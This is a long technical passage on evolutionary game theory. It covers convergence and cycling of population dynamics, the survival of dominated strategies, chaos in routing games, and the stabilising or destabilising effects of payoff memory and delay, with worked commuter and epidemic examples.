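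In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals contest a resource worth 2, and each can display or escalate. An animal that escalates against one that displays takes the whole resource, two that display share it equally, and two that escalate each have an even chance of winning it or suffering an injury worth −4. If a share e of the population escalates, escalating earns 2 − 3e and displaying earns 1 − e. Escalating therefore earns more when e is below ½ and displaying earns more when e is above ½, so an even mixture is evolutionarily stable. Both pure equilibria of the coordination game are also evolutionarily stable, though the one where everyone plays strategy 1 resists only deviations by less than a third of the population. Standard rock-paper-scissors has no evolutionarily stable state, because its only equilibrium satisfies the condition with equality.

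An evolutionarily stable state x* is locally stable under the replicator dynamic because the definition makes the distance from x* fall at every nearby state. However, some states attract the replicator dynamic without being evolutionarily stable. For other rules, the proofs use a slightly stronger condition called regularity. Strategies unused at x* must earn strictly less than those in use, and the inequality that defines evolutionary stability must still hold when payoffs are replaced by their linear approximation near x*. Sandholm (2010) added a penalty to each rule's Lyapunov function for agents using strategies that are unused at x*. The penalty shrinks as agents abandon those strategies, and the original function handles the strategies in use at x*.

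### Supermodular games

When agents reinforce each other's choices, contractivity fails, but the population can still converge if the game is supermodular. In a supermodular game, strategies are ordered from low to high, and when other agents switch to higher strategies, each strategy's payoff rises relative to that of the one below it. In Sandholm's example, traders choose how hard to search for partners, and searching harder is more rewarding when others do the same.

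Suppose these traders choose with random errors, as under logit choice. If one population has at least as many agents above every level of effort as another, its revising agents have stronger incentives to search hard, so it continues to have at least as many above every level. A population that starts with everyone at the lowest level can only move up at first, and because this order is preserved, it keeps moving up until it reaches the lowest equilibrium. Similarly, a population that starts with everyone at the highest level moves down to the highest equilibrium. All other populations end up between these two equilibria.

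If the two limits coincide, every population converges to that state. If they don't, Hofbauer and Sandholm's earlier work shows that populations still converge to some equilibrium from almost all starting states, as long as the payoffs are smooth and the reinforcement is strict. The proof requires choice probabilities that vary smoothly, so it doesn't cover exact best response. Exact best response brings the population into the range between the lowest and highest Nash equilibria, but convergence within that range requires further assumptions.

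### Where convergence is guaranteed

"Global" in the table means that the population approaches equilibrium from every starting state, though different starting states may lead to different equilibria. For the replicator dynamic, this holds only if every strategy is in use at the start. For logit choice, the equilibria are quantal response equilibria. The last column covers both the Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith rules.

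| Game | Replicator | Best response | Logit | BNN and Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Global | Global | Global | Global |
| Strictly contractive | Global | Global | Global | Global |
| Standard rock-paper-scissors | Absent | Global | Global | Global |
| Near a regular evolutionarily stable state | Local | Local | Local, at low noise | Local |
| Supermodular | Local | Local | From almost all states | Local |
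| Rock-paper-scissors with costlier losses | Absent | Absent | Absent at low noise | Absent |

In the supermodular row, "local" refers to equilibria in which everyone's strategy is strictly better than any alternative. Convergence may hold more widely, but there is no general proof.

### Which real situations qualify?

Road traffic is the strongest candidate for settling at an equilibrium, because engineers can measure how delay depends on traffic, and crowding usually makes a road less attractive. The game has a potential if the delay on each road depends only on the total traffic there and drivers differ only in the routes open to them. If two roads affect each other's delays unequally, the game may still be contractive, as long as traffic mainly slows the road it is on. This condition can fail at a junction where a side road gives way to a main road, because drivers on the side road may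 lose more time to main-road traffic than to each other.

Many drivers let a navigation app choose their route. *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* models people who choose among such intermediaries, which then choose the final strategies. If the intermediaries are suitably designed, the population still converges, but to an equilibrium among the outcomes they allow. For instance, if no app sends more than half of its users down a residential street, the equilibrium stays within that limit.

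Fishing grounds and crowded shops resemble roads, since newcomers mostly reduce the payoff of others who made the same choice. With technical standards and languages, newcomers raise it instead. Simple models of these choices have a potential or are supermodular, so the theory predicts that people will settle at an equilibrium, but which one depends on where they started. Payoffs in such settings are much harder to measure than travel times, so the modeller often assumes the condition that guarantees convergence instead of checking it.

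The guarantees are weakest when two populations respond only to each other. Tax inspectors do best to inspect when evasion is common, and taxpayers do best to evade when inspections are rare. If payoffs don't depend on what others in the same group do, crowding can't steady either group's choices. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that a smooth game of this kind can be contractive only if the inequality always holds with equality, as it does when one side's gain is the other's loss. Even then, populations of imitators can keep cycling. Inspection rarely fits that case, since a fine that ruins a taxpayer may be worth little to the inspector.

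## When does the population cycle or keep using inferior strategies?

In rock-paper-scissors, a population can cycle forever without reaching the game's only equilibrium. When rock is common, paper does well and gains users, which then favours scissors, and then rock again. Whether these cycles die out depends on the payoffs and on how agents revise their strategies.

### Three ways round the same equilibrium

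Let a win pay w and a loss cost l. Under the replicator dynamic, each share's percentage growth rate is its payoff minus the average payoff, so the logarithm of the product of the three shares changes at the rate

F_R + F_P + F_S − 3F̄ = (w − l)(1 − 3q),

where q = x_R x_P + x_P x_S + x_S x_R. The number q is 1/3 when the shares are equal and smaller in every other state.

If wins and losses are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the product never changes, which produces the closed loops mentioned earlier. If a population starts with 50% on rock and 25% on each of the others, the product stays at 1/32 and each share swings between 19% and 50%. Rock returns to its starting share after a full circuit, so its payoff, the share of scissors minus the share of paper, averages zero over the circuit. The same holds for the other two strategies, so each share averages a third.

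If a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it (l > w), the product of the three shares shrinks towards zero and the population spirals outwards. Nearly everyone plays rock for a while, then paper, then scissors. While rock dominates, paper's share grows at rate w and scissors' share declines at rate l. With l = 2 and w = 1, the logarithm of scissors' share falls twice as much as that of paper's share rises, so scissors later take twice as long to recover. Each spell lasts about twice as long as the one before. A finite population of imitators would soon lose a strategy permanently.

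Under best response the swings stay bounded. The population heads straight towards the currently best strategy and turns when another catches up. With l = 2 and w = 1, the path settles into a triangle with these corners:

| Turning point | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock to paper | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Paper to scissors | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| Scissors to rock | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |

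At the first corner, rock earns 2/7 − 2 × 1/7 = 0 and paper earns 4/7 − 2 × 2/7 = 0, so they tie. Revising agents then choose paper until the other two shares have halved. This takes about 0.69 units of time and brings the population to the second corner. An agent revises about twice per circuit. The cycle is called the Shapley triangle, after Lloyd Shapley, who found the first such cycle in 1964 in a related learning process for two players.

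Cycling doesn't lower these agents' average payoff. That payoff is −q, which reaches its minimum of −1/3 at the equilibrium. It is always slightly higher on the triangle, because uneven shares produce more ties.

Sandholm shows that the logit, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith dynamics also approach closed loops in this game. The three shares add up to one, so the population state has only two dimensions, and in two dimensions a population that can't leave a region with no rest point must approach a loop. Logit choice cycles only when noise is low. At noise levels above 1/6, the equal split is stable because errors move the population back toward it faster than payoffs move it away.

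With four strategies, the motion can be chaotic. Sandholm gives an example under the replicator dynamic in which two populations that start almost alike soon behave quite differently.

### How a dominated strategy survives

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy has a higher payoff in every population state. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that under most reasonable rules for switching strategies, agents who at least roughly follow payoffs sometimes keep using a dominated strategy.

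The simplest construction starts with the costly version of rock-paper-scissors and adds a fourth strategy, "twin", which has the same payoffs as scissors. Under Smith's rule, scissors and twin attract equally many agents from rock and paper and lose the same percentage of their users, so their shares become equal while the population keeps cycling. Subtracting a small amount d from twin's payoff in every state means that scissors strictly dominates twin, but it changes the mean dynamic only slightly. The cycle therefore also moves only slightly, and twin keeps its users.

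Agents adopt the inferior strategy twin because it pays much more than paper whenever paper is common, so paper players who happen to consider twin switch to it. Twin players move to scissors, but only at the rate d. With l = 2 and w = 1, Sandholm reports that twin repeatedly reaches at least 10% of the population when d is up to 0.31, and at least 1% when d is up to 0.66.

Hofbauer and Sandholm's general theorem covers every rule that meets four conditions:

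- Continuity: small changes in payoffs or shares never cause disproportionately large changes in the motion.
- Positive correlation holds.
- The population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- Innovation: away from equilibrium, a best strategy that nobody uses gains users.

For each such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy's share of the population stays above some fixed positive level forever, from all starting states except a set that can be made arbitrarily small. Positive correlation excludes the trivial case in which a bad strategy survives through random errors, as it does under logit choice.

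Not every rule in this class cycles in rock-paper-scissors, so the general proof needs a different game. Hofbauer and Sandholm built one with three strategies, using two circles centred on the equal split. Inside the smaller circle, payoffs favour the more common strategies and drive the population outwards. Outside the larger circle, they favour the rarer strategies and drive it back in. Payoffs change gradually from one pattern to the other in the ring between the circles, which contains no equilibrium. Any rule that meets the conditions therefore cycles in the ring. If a twin is added to this game, innovation keeps it from dying out, because each cycle passes through states where the twin is a best strategy.

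Two familiar rules are exceptions to the theorem. Best response isn't continuous, and agents who follow it never choose a dominated strategy. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of twin to scissors players shrinks at the constant rate d, so twin disappears. But neither exception is robust. If imitators occasionally pick a strategy from a list, as in the mixture of imitation and Smith's rule described earlier, the theorem applies again. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) found that dominated strategies can survive even under pure imitation, when it favours rare or common strategies. For instance, an agent would favour rare strategies if she met several people and gave equal weight to each strategy she saw, however many of them used it.

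Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that anyone who noticed that twin is always worse would drop it, but they point out that noticing it requires knowing the payoffs in all states, and their agents see only the current ones. The twin also survives only if the population keeps changing. If the population settles down, payoffs settle too, and under these rules the resting state is an equilibrium in which nobody uses a dominated strategy.

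### Chaos when everyone adjusts at once

The commuters have a potential, so in continuous time every rule with positive correlation takes them to x = 0.8. That guarantee assumes that few of them move at a time. Suppose instead that every driver reconsiders every morning and responds to yesterday's traffic, so that the odds of taking route A change to

x′/(1 − x′) = x/(1 − x) × exp(−κ(10x − 8)).

Here 10x − 8 is the number of minutes by which A was slower, and κ measures how strongly drivers react to each minute. This rule is the multiplicative weights update, a standard algorithm in machine learning and a discrete-time analogue of the replicator dynamic.

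Near the equilibrium, a deviation z from 0.8 becomes (1 − 1.6κ)z the next day, where 1.6 is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2. If κ is below 0.625, the deviation shrinks steadily. Between 0.625 and 1.25 it changes sign each day but still shrinks, and above 1.25 it grows. The drivers still move toward the peak of the potential, but they overshoot it and end up at a lower potential on the other side. At κ = 1.5, the share on A eventually alternates between 94% and 66%.

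Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, worked out the general case for two routes. Let b be the equilibrium share on the first route. Let a be κ times the change in the difference between the two travel times when everyone moves from one route to the other. The equilibrium becomes unstable when

a > 2/(b(1 − b)).

For the commuters, a is 10κ and the limit is 12.5. If b is one half, the limit is 8, and above it almost every starting state leads to a two-day cycle. For any other b, chaos appears once a is large enough. For the commuters it has appeared by κ = 2.1, because a three-day cycle exists there. A cycle of length three implies cycles of every length, and pairs of starting states whose paths repeatedly come close together and separate. But these starting states may be so few that a typical town still settles into a regular cycle.

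In the games that Chotibut and colleagues study, delays are proportional to total traffic, so more traffic raises a but leaves b unchanged. Enough traffic therefore makes the equilibrium unstable, however cautiously drivers react. How much this matters for real roads depends on numbers that the theorem does not specify. At κ = 1.25, a route that was one minute slower loses 71% of its odds overnight, which seems far too strong a reaction for commuters with any inertia. If a full road took 100 minutes longer than an empty one and b were still 0.8, a loss of 12% per minute would be enough to make the equilibrium unstable.

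The time average of x is exactly b, with or without chaos. Each day the logarithm of the odds falls by a(x − b), and because it stays within fixed limits, these changes must average zero. The average trip, however, exceeds the equilibrium time of 20 minutes by 10 times the variance of x, or 12 seconds in the two-day cycle above. When two identical roads have delays proportional to traffic and demand is very high, nearly everyone crowds onto a single road each day, and the average delay approaches twice the minimum.

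Chaos can also arise when drivers differ. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved that a large and diverse population of learners can behave chaotically, and that this can leave everyone worse off. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and found that the range of settings in which play settled down shrank to nothing as the number of players grew. But the players in these games are not anonymous, and random payoffs lack the regularity of congestion, so the result is weak evidence about traffic.

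### What the impossibility theorem excludes

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a game for which no game dynamics are "Nash convergent", in either continuous or discrete time. No rule, however clever, is therefore Nash convergent in every game. How much this rules out depends on how the paper defines its terms.

- Game dynamics are a continuous, deterministic rule that takes the current state to later states and leaves every Nash equilibrium at rest.
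- They are Nash convergent if some continuous function of the state strictly decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

The proof uses a two-player game with three strategies per player, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. If such a function existed, the whole space of states would flow into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible because the tube has a hole through the middle, and a continuous flow can't create a hole in the space of states, which has none.

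The theorem is weaker than Milionis and colleagues' summary of it, which says that some starting points never lead to equilibrium. Their paper also describes a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves the population straight towards it from any state, slowing down as the players' possible gains from switching vanish. In the game with the loop, every path under this rule approaches some equilibrium, either the chosen one or another on the way. The rule still isn't Nash convergent, because some paths run from one point of the loop to another, and the function would have to decrease along such a path but must have the same value at both ends. In practice, small disturbances could repeatedly push the population along the loop and let it slide back across.

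The same rule is Nash convergent in every nondegenerate game, a class that includes almost all games. It isn't a plausible account of behaviour, since somebody must first compute the equilibrium, which can be extremely hard. Allowing approximate equilibria doesn't remove the problem either. For some small ε, a set of games with positive volume has no dynamics that converge in this sense to the ε-Nash equilibria. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version, puts the limit of its method at an ε of about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The extension to approximate equilibria assumes that the population stops changing at every one of them, which is a strong assumption when agents can still gain by switching.

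The theorem does not cover random rules or rules that rest at quantal response equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) describes a rule of the second kind that can make a logit equilibrium locally stable in any game with smooth payoffs.

A 2003 result by Hart and Mas-Colell is more discouraging for simple agents. It covers rules under which each population ignores the other populations' payoffs, as all the rules in the earlier sections do. In one example, three populations are arranged in a circle. Each chooses heads or tails and wants to differ from the next. In the only equilibrium, every population is evenly split. Sandholm explains that, apart from borderline cases, no rule of this kind makes this equilibrium stable. If the rule also rests only at Nash equilibria, almost no starting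 state leads to the equilibrium.

### Bars, minorities and shared signals

Agents may also use different rules of thumb. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagined 100 people who decide each Thursday whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, and people know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person has several ways of forecasting attendance, such as repeating last week's figure or averaging the last four weeks, and acts on the one that has recently been most accurate.

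No forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If all 100 people expected 40 to attend, all 100 would go. In Arthur's simulations, attendance soon averaged about 60 but never stopped fluctuating. When too many people relied on forecasts below 60, the bar filled up and people trusted those forecasts less. The mix of forecasts in use therefore kept changing, but on average about 60% of them were below 60.

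*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) reduced this to the minority game. An odd number N of agents choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Agents see only which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2ᵐ possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history. Each agent receives a few random tables, usually two, and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

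The fluctuations depend mainly on the ratio 2ᵐ/N, as Savit, Manuca and Riolo showed in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, and Phase Transitions* (1999). When the memory m is short relative to the population N, many agents hold nearly the same tables and switch sides together, so the number on each side fluctuates much more than if everyone tossed a coin. When memory is very long, the tables have little in common and the fluctuations are close to those of coin tossing. In between, agents do better than chance because groups with opposite habits cancel each other out. When each agent has two tables, fluctuations are smallest at a ratio of about 0.34, which for 101 agents means remembering about five rounds.

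"Memory" is a misleading name for m. Cavagna found in 1999 that fluctuations stay almost the same if all agents receive the same random signal instead of the true history. A shared signal with few possible values, like the faulty traffic report mentioned earlier, keeps individual deviations from cancelling out. For a fixed m, the fluctuations therefore grow in proportion to N instead of √N.

### What can still be predicted

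When a population doesn't settle, its time average may still equal the equilibrium, as it does for commuters who overreact and for standard rock-paper-scissors under the replicator dynamic. But if a loss in that game subtracts twice as much as a win adds, each spell dominated by one strategy lasts twice as long as the previous one. At the end of a long scissors spell, the population has spent about 4/7 of all its time on scissors, 2/7 on paper and 1/7 on rock. These shares are a corner of the Shapley triangle, and the time average keeps moving round that triangle instead of converging.

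Even when a time average converges, it doesn't show how large the swings are, which determines how much harm they do. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, therefore predict a distribution, the share of time that a typical path spends in each range of states. This distribution can be used to calculate the long-run average of any quantity that varies continuously with the state, including travel time. A town can have more than one such distribution, so the forecast may depend on the town's starting state, and chaotic and regular behaviour can coexist.

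A limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby paths approach, supports a more specific forecast because it gives the order of events. Sandholm mentions shops that charge different prices for the same good. In several models, an equilibrium with dispersed prices exists but is unstable, and prices keep cycling. Researchers can't distinguish such a cycle from an equilibrium by observing many prices at one moment, but they can by following the same shops over time. Laboratory experiments, covered in a later section, have looked for cycles in this way.

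The most general proposal, from Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, is to predict the set of states to which a population can return by following its dynamic with occasional, arbitrarily small nudges. Such a set exists for every game and every continuous rule, but how much it excludes varies greatly. It contains only x = 0.8 for the commuters under Smith's rule, but every possible state for standard rock-paper-scissors under the replicator dynamic.

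## What happens when payoffs respond with delay or memory?

So far, payoffs have depended only on what the population is doing now, but real agents often act on older information. A driver may rely on an hour-old traffic report or on her average travel time over the past month. She may also extrapolate, and avoid a road that is filling up but not yet full. In an epidemic, the delay is in the environment, because staying home lowers the number of infections only gradually, and that number affects how much caution is worth.

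### A loop with memory

In 2019, Park and colleagues gathered these cases under one definition. A payoff dynamics model has a memory q, which is a finite list of numbers, and two functions:

q̇ = G(q, x) and p = H(q, x).

G determines how the memory changes, and H determines the current payoffs p from the memory and the population state x. Agents revise their strategies in response to p, which changes x, and x in turn affects the memory. An ordinary population game is the special case p = F(x), where payoffs do not depend on the memory.

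The definition also requires that if the population stops moving, payoffs approach those of an ordinary population game, called the stationary game. For example, a smoothed travel time approaches the true one if traffic stays the same. Under rules with Nash stationarity, such as Smith's, the population can therefore rest only at Nash equilibria of the stationary game. Memory can affect whether the population reaches these equilibria, but it doesn't change where they are.

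### How much delay the commuters tolerate

Suppose the commuters use logit choice with noise level 1, but react to travel times from τ ago. Time is in units of the average interval between one driver's revisions. The rest point is still x = 0.71. Near it, as calculated earlier, each extra percentage point of drivers on route A makes a revising driver about 2.06 points less likely to choose A. Call this number b (in general, b = 10x(1 − x)/η). A small deviation z then follows

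ż(t) = −z(t) − b z(t − τ).

The first term arises because revising drivers give up their old choices, including the excess ones. The second term is their reaction to past traffic. If the excess has gone by the time they react, they push the share too far the other way.

On the border between shrinking and growing swings, the deviation is a steady wave, z = cos ωt. Substituting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives

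b cos ωτ = −1 and b sin ωτ = ω.

Squaring and adding gives b² = 1 + ω², so ω ≈ 1.80. The cosine condition then gives ωτ ≈ 2.08, so τ ≈ 1.16. With any longer delay, small deviations grow into lasting swings. Near this critical delay, one full swing takes about 3.5 revision intervals.

At noise level 10, b is 0.25, so the condition b cos ωτ = −1 would require cos ωτ = −4, which is impossible. The rest point is stable without delay and could lose stability only by passing through a steady wave. Since a steady wave requires this condition, no delay destabilises the rest point.

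| Noise level η | Share on A | b | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.79 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2.06 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.12 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.25 | No limit |

The limit disappears at a noise level of about 2.26, where b equals 1. As noise falls towards zero, so does the tolerable delay.

Because the delay is measured in revision intervals, a town can tolerate older traffic reports when its drivers reconsider their routes less often. If one driver in twenty reconsiders each day, reports can be 23 days old before the swings start. If navigation apps update routes every five minutes and are equally sensitive to travel times, the swings start when the data is more than six minutes old.

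### Passivity

The delay calculation works because the example has two strategies and a simple delay. For more complicated loops, Park and colleagues used passivity, an idea from engineering.

Consider a cart on a track. Someone pushing it supplies energy at a rate of force times speed, and the cart's energy of motion rises by at most that amount, or less if there is friction. The cart can later give energy back, for instance by compressing a spring, but it can never release more than it started with plus what it has absorbed. In general, a component with input u and output y is passive if it has a storage function V, never negative, such that

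dV/dt ≤ u·y.

If two passive components are connected so that each absorbs the energy the other releases, their total stored energy cannot grow. With some friction, that energy usually falls until the system comes to rest.

For a population, the relevant flow of "energy" is ẋ·ṗ, the sum over strategies of the rate of change of each strategy's share times the rate of change of its payoff. It is positive when strategies gaining users are also gaining payoff. The "δ" in the following terms means they refer to these rates of change instead of levels, so they can be used without knowing the equilibrium in advance.

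- A revision rule is δ-passive if some function S(x, p) ≥ 0 satisfies dS/dt ≤ ẋ·ṗ.
- A payoff mechanism is δ-antipassive if some function L(x, q) ≥ 0 satisfies dL/dt ≤ −ẋ·ṗ, and L is zero exactly when payoffs match the stationary game.

Adding the two inequalities gives d(S + L)/dt ≤ 0, so S + L can serve as a Lyapunov function for the whole loop. Proving that the population settles also requires S to be zero whenever the agents are at rest and to fall whenever payoffs are constant but agents are still moving. The quantities listed earlier for the logit, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith rules in contractive games all meet these conditions. A contractive game without memory always has ẋ·ṗ ≤ 0, so L = 0 is enough.

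Suppose the commuters follow Smith's rule but see a smoothed travel time r for route A, which moves towards the true time at rate μ:

ṙ = μ(12 + 10x − r).

Here L = μ(12 + 10x − r)²/20 measures how wrong the report is. If r is below 20, S = (1 − x)(20 − r)²/2 measures the saving that drivers on B believe they are missing. However slowly the report adjusts, S + L falls until the report is accurate and nobody expects to save time by switching, which happens only at x = 0.8. Traffic therefore still settles when these drivers see a long average of past traffic. Under logit choice, it may not settle when drivers see an exact figure of a fixed age.

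Smoothing payoffs can destabilize the equilibrium in some contractive games. In standard rock-paper-scissors, logit choice converges to the equal split at any noise level if agents respond to current payoffs. If payoffs are smoothed at rate μ = 1, the same linear calculation shows that the equal split is unstable when noise is below about 0.29. By the time paper's high payoff appears in the smoothed payoffs, scissors is already the better choice.

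### Noise as friction

Logit choice satisfies a stronger inequality than δ-passivity requires. For two routes,

dS/dt ≤ ẋ·ṗ − 4ηẋ²,

where ẋ in the last term is the rate of change of the share on A. This extra loss, or surplus, comes from the effort cost in logit choice. The marginal cost of choosing A more often is η ln(x/(1 − x)), which rises by at least 4η per unit of x. The further the population is from its target, the faster it therefore uses up the gain that S measures.

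A payoff mechanism may have a deficit, meaning it feeds energy into the loop. With delayed travel times, ẋ·ṗ is −10 times the current flow towards A times the flow τ ago. At worst the two flows are equal and opposite, and the mechanism supplies 10ẋ². The surplus exceeds this if 4η > 10, so at noise levels above 2.5 the commuters settle from any starting state, whatever the delay. The exact calculation for small deviations gave a threshold of 2.26, which is only slightly lower.

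Park and colleagues proved more generally that the population settles at a quantal response equilibrium if the rule's surplus is larger than the payoff mechanism's deficit. A fixed delay falls outside their definition because it requires remembering a whole stretch of past traffic instead of a finite list of numbers, but the same inequality applies. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith rules have no surplus to offset a deficit. The errors that move commuters away from the Nash equilibrium can therefore also keep them from oscillating.

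### Smoothing, forecasting and a second test

Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications*, studied mechanisms that need only one memory variable per strategy. Let u be the current payoffs and s a smoothed version of them. Apart from a scale factor, the agents respond to

p = s + c(u − s).

Agents see smoothed payoffs when c = 0, see current payoffs when c = 1, and extrapolate the recent trend when c is above 1. With c = −1 and a smoothing rate of 2/τ, the formula is a standard approximation of a delay τ. For the commuters at noise level 1, this approximation gives a delay limit of 2/(b − 1) ≈ 1.89 instead of 1.16. It correctly predicts that the limit disappears when b falls to 1, but it would be a poor guide to how stale a report may be.

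δ-passivity has a gap, because the replicator dynamic and other imitative rules don't satisfy it. Hankins and colleagues therefore also used counterclockwise dissipativity. Under positive correlation, Σᵢ ẋᵢpᵢ is positive whenever the shares are moving. If payoffs are bounded, a mechanism is counterclockwise dissipative when the running total of this sum over time has an upper limit, however the population moves. Agents whose movement always adds to a limited total must eventually slow down. (With shares on the horizontal axis and payoffs on the vertical, such a mechanism traces its loops counterclockwise on balance.)

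In a potential game without memory, the running total equals the change in potential, so it is bounded. In rock-paper-scissors, the total can grow each time the population completes a cycle. A memoryless game passes this test exactly when it has a potential. The test therefore excludes many contractive games, though it covers more rules than δ-passivity does.

Memory affects the two kinds of potential game in opposite ways. If the commuters' reports lag, A still looks good while its share rises and bad while it falls. Every swing then adds to the total, so smoothing fails the test. In the coordination game, a lag makes a growing strategy look worse than it is, and smoothing passes. Extrapolation passes for the commuters but fails in the coordination game. Hankins and colleagues combined the two notions to prove convergence for a class of modified payoffs. Their result covers exact best response,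 which other passivity results often exclude because agents' choices change abruptly under it.

Earlier results based on counterclockwise dissipativity showed that populations converge, but they supplied no Lyapunov function and so no limit on how far a population may stray first. Jeng and Martins found one for anticipatory payoffs,

p = F(x) + k(F(x) − F(q)), with q̇ = λ(x − q).

Here q is a smoothed population state and k is the strength of the extrapolation. When traffic changes slowly, agents respond to roughly the payoffs expected k/λ from now. For the commuters, the Lyapunov function is

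5(x − 0.8)² + 5k(x − q)².

The first term measures how far the potential is below its peak, and the second measures how far the smoothed state is from the current one. The sum never rises under any rule with positive correlation and Nash stationarity, including imitation with a little independent search. So if x and q both start at 0.7, the share of the town on A stays between 0.7 and 0.9.

A planner can produce the same effect as drivers' anticipation by charging a toll on roads where congestion is growing and paying a rebate where it is shrinking. The toll is zero when traffic is steady, so it doesn't change the equilibrium. Jeng and Martins simulated a three-route network in which everyone starts on a road that takes 20 minutes, while the alternatives take 4 or 5. Traffic reached equilibrium within a fraction of a time unit without the toll, but the toll's damping slowed the adjustment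 in this case because drivers switched gradually.

### Agents who remember

Agents can also have memory. The replicator dynamic has an equivalent form in which each strategy's score is the running total of its past payoffs, and its share of the population is proportional to the exponential of its score. A higher-order replicator dynamic adds to each score the output of a filter applied to the same payoffs.

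In standard rock-paper-scissors, the ordinary replicator dynamic circles the equal split forever. *Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* gives an example where the extra signal is the sum of two fading memories of payoffs, with decay rates 1 and 2. Recent payoffs then count for more than old ones, and a population that starts near the equal split spirals into it. In any contractive game, a strictly passive filter has the same effect near any isolated equilibrium where all strategies are in use. For this kind of filter, passivity means that its response to a steady wave is never more than a quarter of a cycle out of step with the wave.

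Abdelraouf and colleagues showed that this condition is close to necessary. For every stable filter of this kind that isn't passive, there is a strictly contractive game with an equilibrium that the filter makes unstable. Their example smooths payoffs twice in succession. When payoffs oscillate with a period shorter than about 4.4 time units, the smoothed signal lags by more than a quarter of a cycle, and in a variant of rock-paper-scissors the agents reinforce the swings they are reacting to. The construction needs at least three strategies, and this filter cannot destabilise a strictly contractive game with linear payoffs and only two strategies.

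Memory of this sort cannot stabilise every equilibrium. At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, a small deviation grows steadily in one direction instead of oscillating. Abdelraouf and colleagues proved that adding a stable filter to the replicator dynamic cannot stabilise such an equilibrium if the filter has no instantaneous response to payoffs.

Forgetting can help agents settle, but away from Nash equilibrium. If scores fade at rate a and grow at k times the payoffs, the rest points are logit equilibria with noise level η = a/k. This rule, mentioned earlier, can stabilise a logit equilibrium in any game with smooth payoffs. At such an equilibrium with n strategies, an agent can gain at most η ln n by switching, which is about 0.7 minutes for the commuters at noise level 1. Lower noise reduces this bound but may make the equilibrium unstable.

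### Epidemics

An epidemic can give payoffs a memory that neither the agents nor a planner chose. In the model of Park and colleagues mentioned earlier, a planner pays for safer behaviour and immunity is temporary. The memory consists of the infected share, the recovered share and a variable that adjusts the payments. Park and colleagues used δ-passivity to design payments that bring infections to the lowest level the budget can sustain in the long run. The resulting Lyapunov function also limits the infected share and the planner's spending at all times. These limits matter because policies that steer the transmission rate directly tend to let infections climb far above their eventual level first.

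Without a planner, the outcome can depend on how people revise. Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026), in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*, studied a disease that leaves no immunity. If a share x of people keep their distance, the infected share I follows

İ = β(1 − x)I(1 − I) − γI,

where β is the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. The payoffs from distancing depend on both x and I. In one example, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, and both choices pay the same when half the population keeps its distance and 20% are infected. This state is a rest point under both logit choice and the replicator dynamic.

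Maitra and colleagues measure rationality as the inverse of the noise level. They proved that the rest point is stable under logit choice if rationality is below 14, which means the noise level is above about 0.07. In their simulations, the population settled at the rest point when rationality was 13.5 but not when it was 14.5. Under the replicator dynamic, the population kept oscillating, with about 27% infected and 39% keeping their distance on average.

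Three effects near the rest point determine the stability threshold. Distancing reinforces itself because its advantage grows by 0.3 per unit of x. Under logit choice with rationality σ, this amplifies deviations at a rate of 0.3σ/4 = 0.075σ. Two effects dampen them: revising agents give up their old choices at rate 1, and deviations in infections decay at rate 0.05. The effects balance when 0.075σ = 1.05, so the threshold is σ = 14. Under imitation, the damping at rate 1 is absent, so deviations grow because the reinforcement of 0.075 exceeds the 0.05 from infections. This result depends on the speed of imitation, and the same rest point would be locally stable if imitators switched at less than two-thirds of the assumed rate.

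In another example, low rationality can eliminate the disease. With β = 0.75 and γ = 0.45, infections die out if more than 40% of people keep their distance. Without infections, people gain nothing by distancing, so highly rational agents stop doing it and the disease returns. If rationality is below about 1.69, errors alone keep more than 40% at a distance, and a small outbreak dies out. This is partly because there are only two options, so purely random choice puts half the population on the safe one. With one safe option and three risky ones, random choice would put only a quarter on the safe one, too few to stop the disease.

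## Which equilibrium survives when agents make occasional mistakes?

When a game has several stable equilibria, the population's starting state determines which one it reaches under the mean dynamic. In the coordination game, a population can therefore get stuck on the worse strategy. But a finite population whose agents sometimes make mistakes keeps moving between the two equilibria, and may spend far more time at one than at the other.

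### Why the starting point stops mattering

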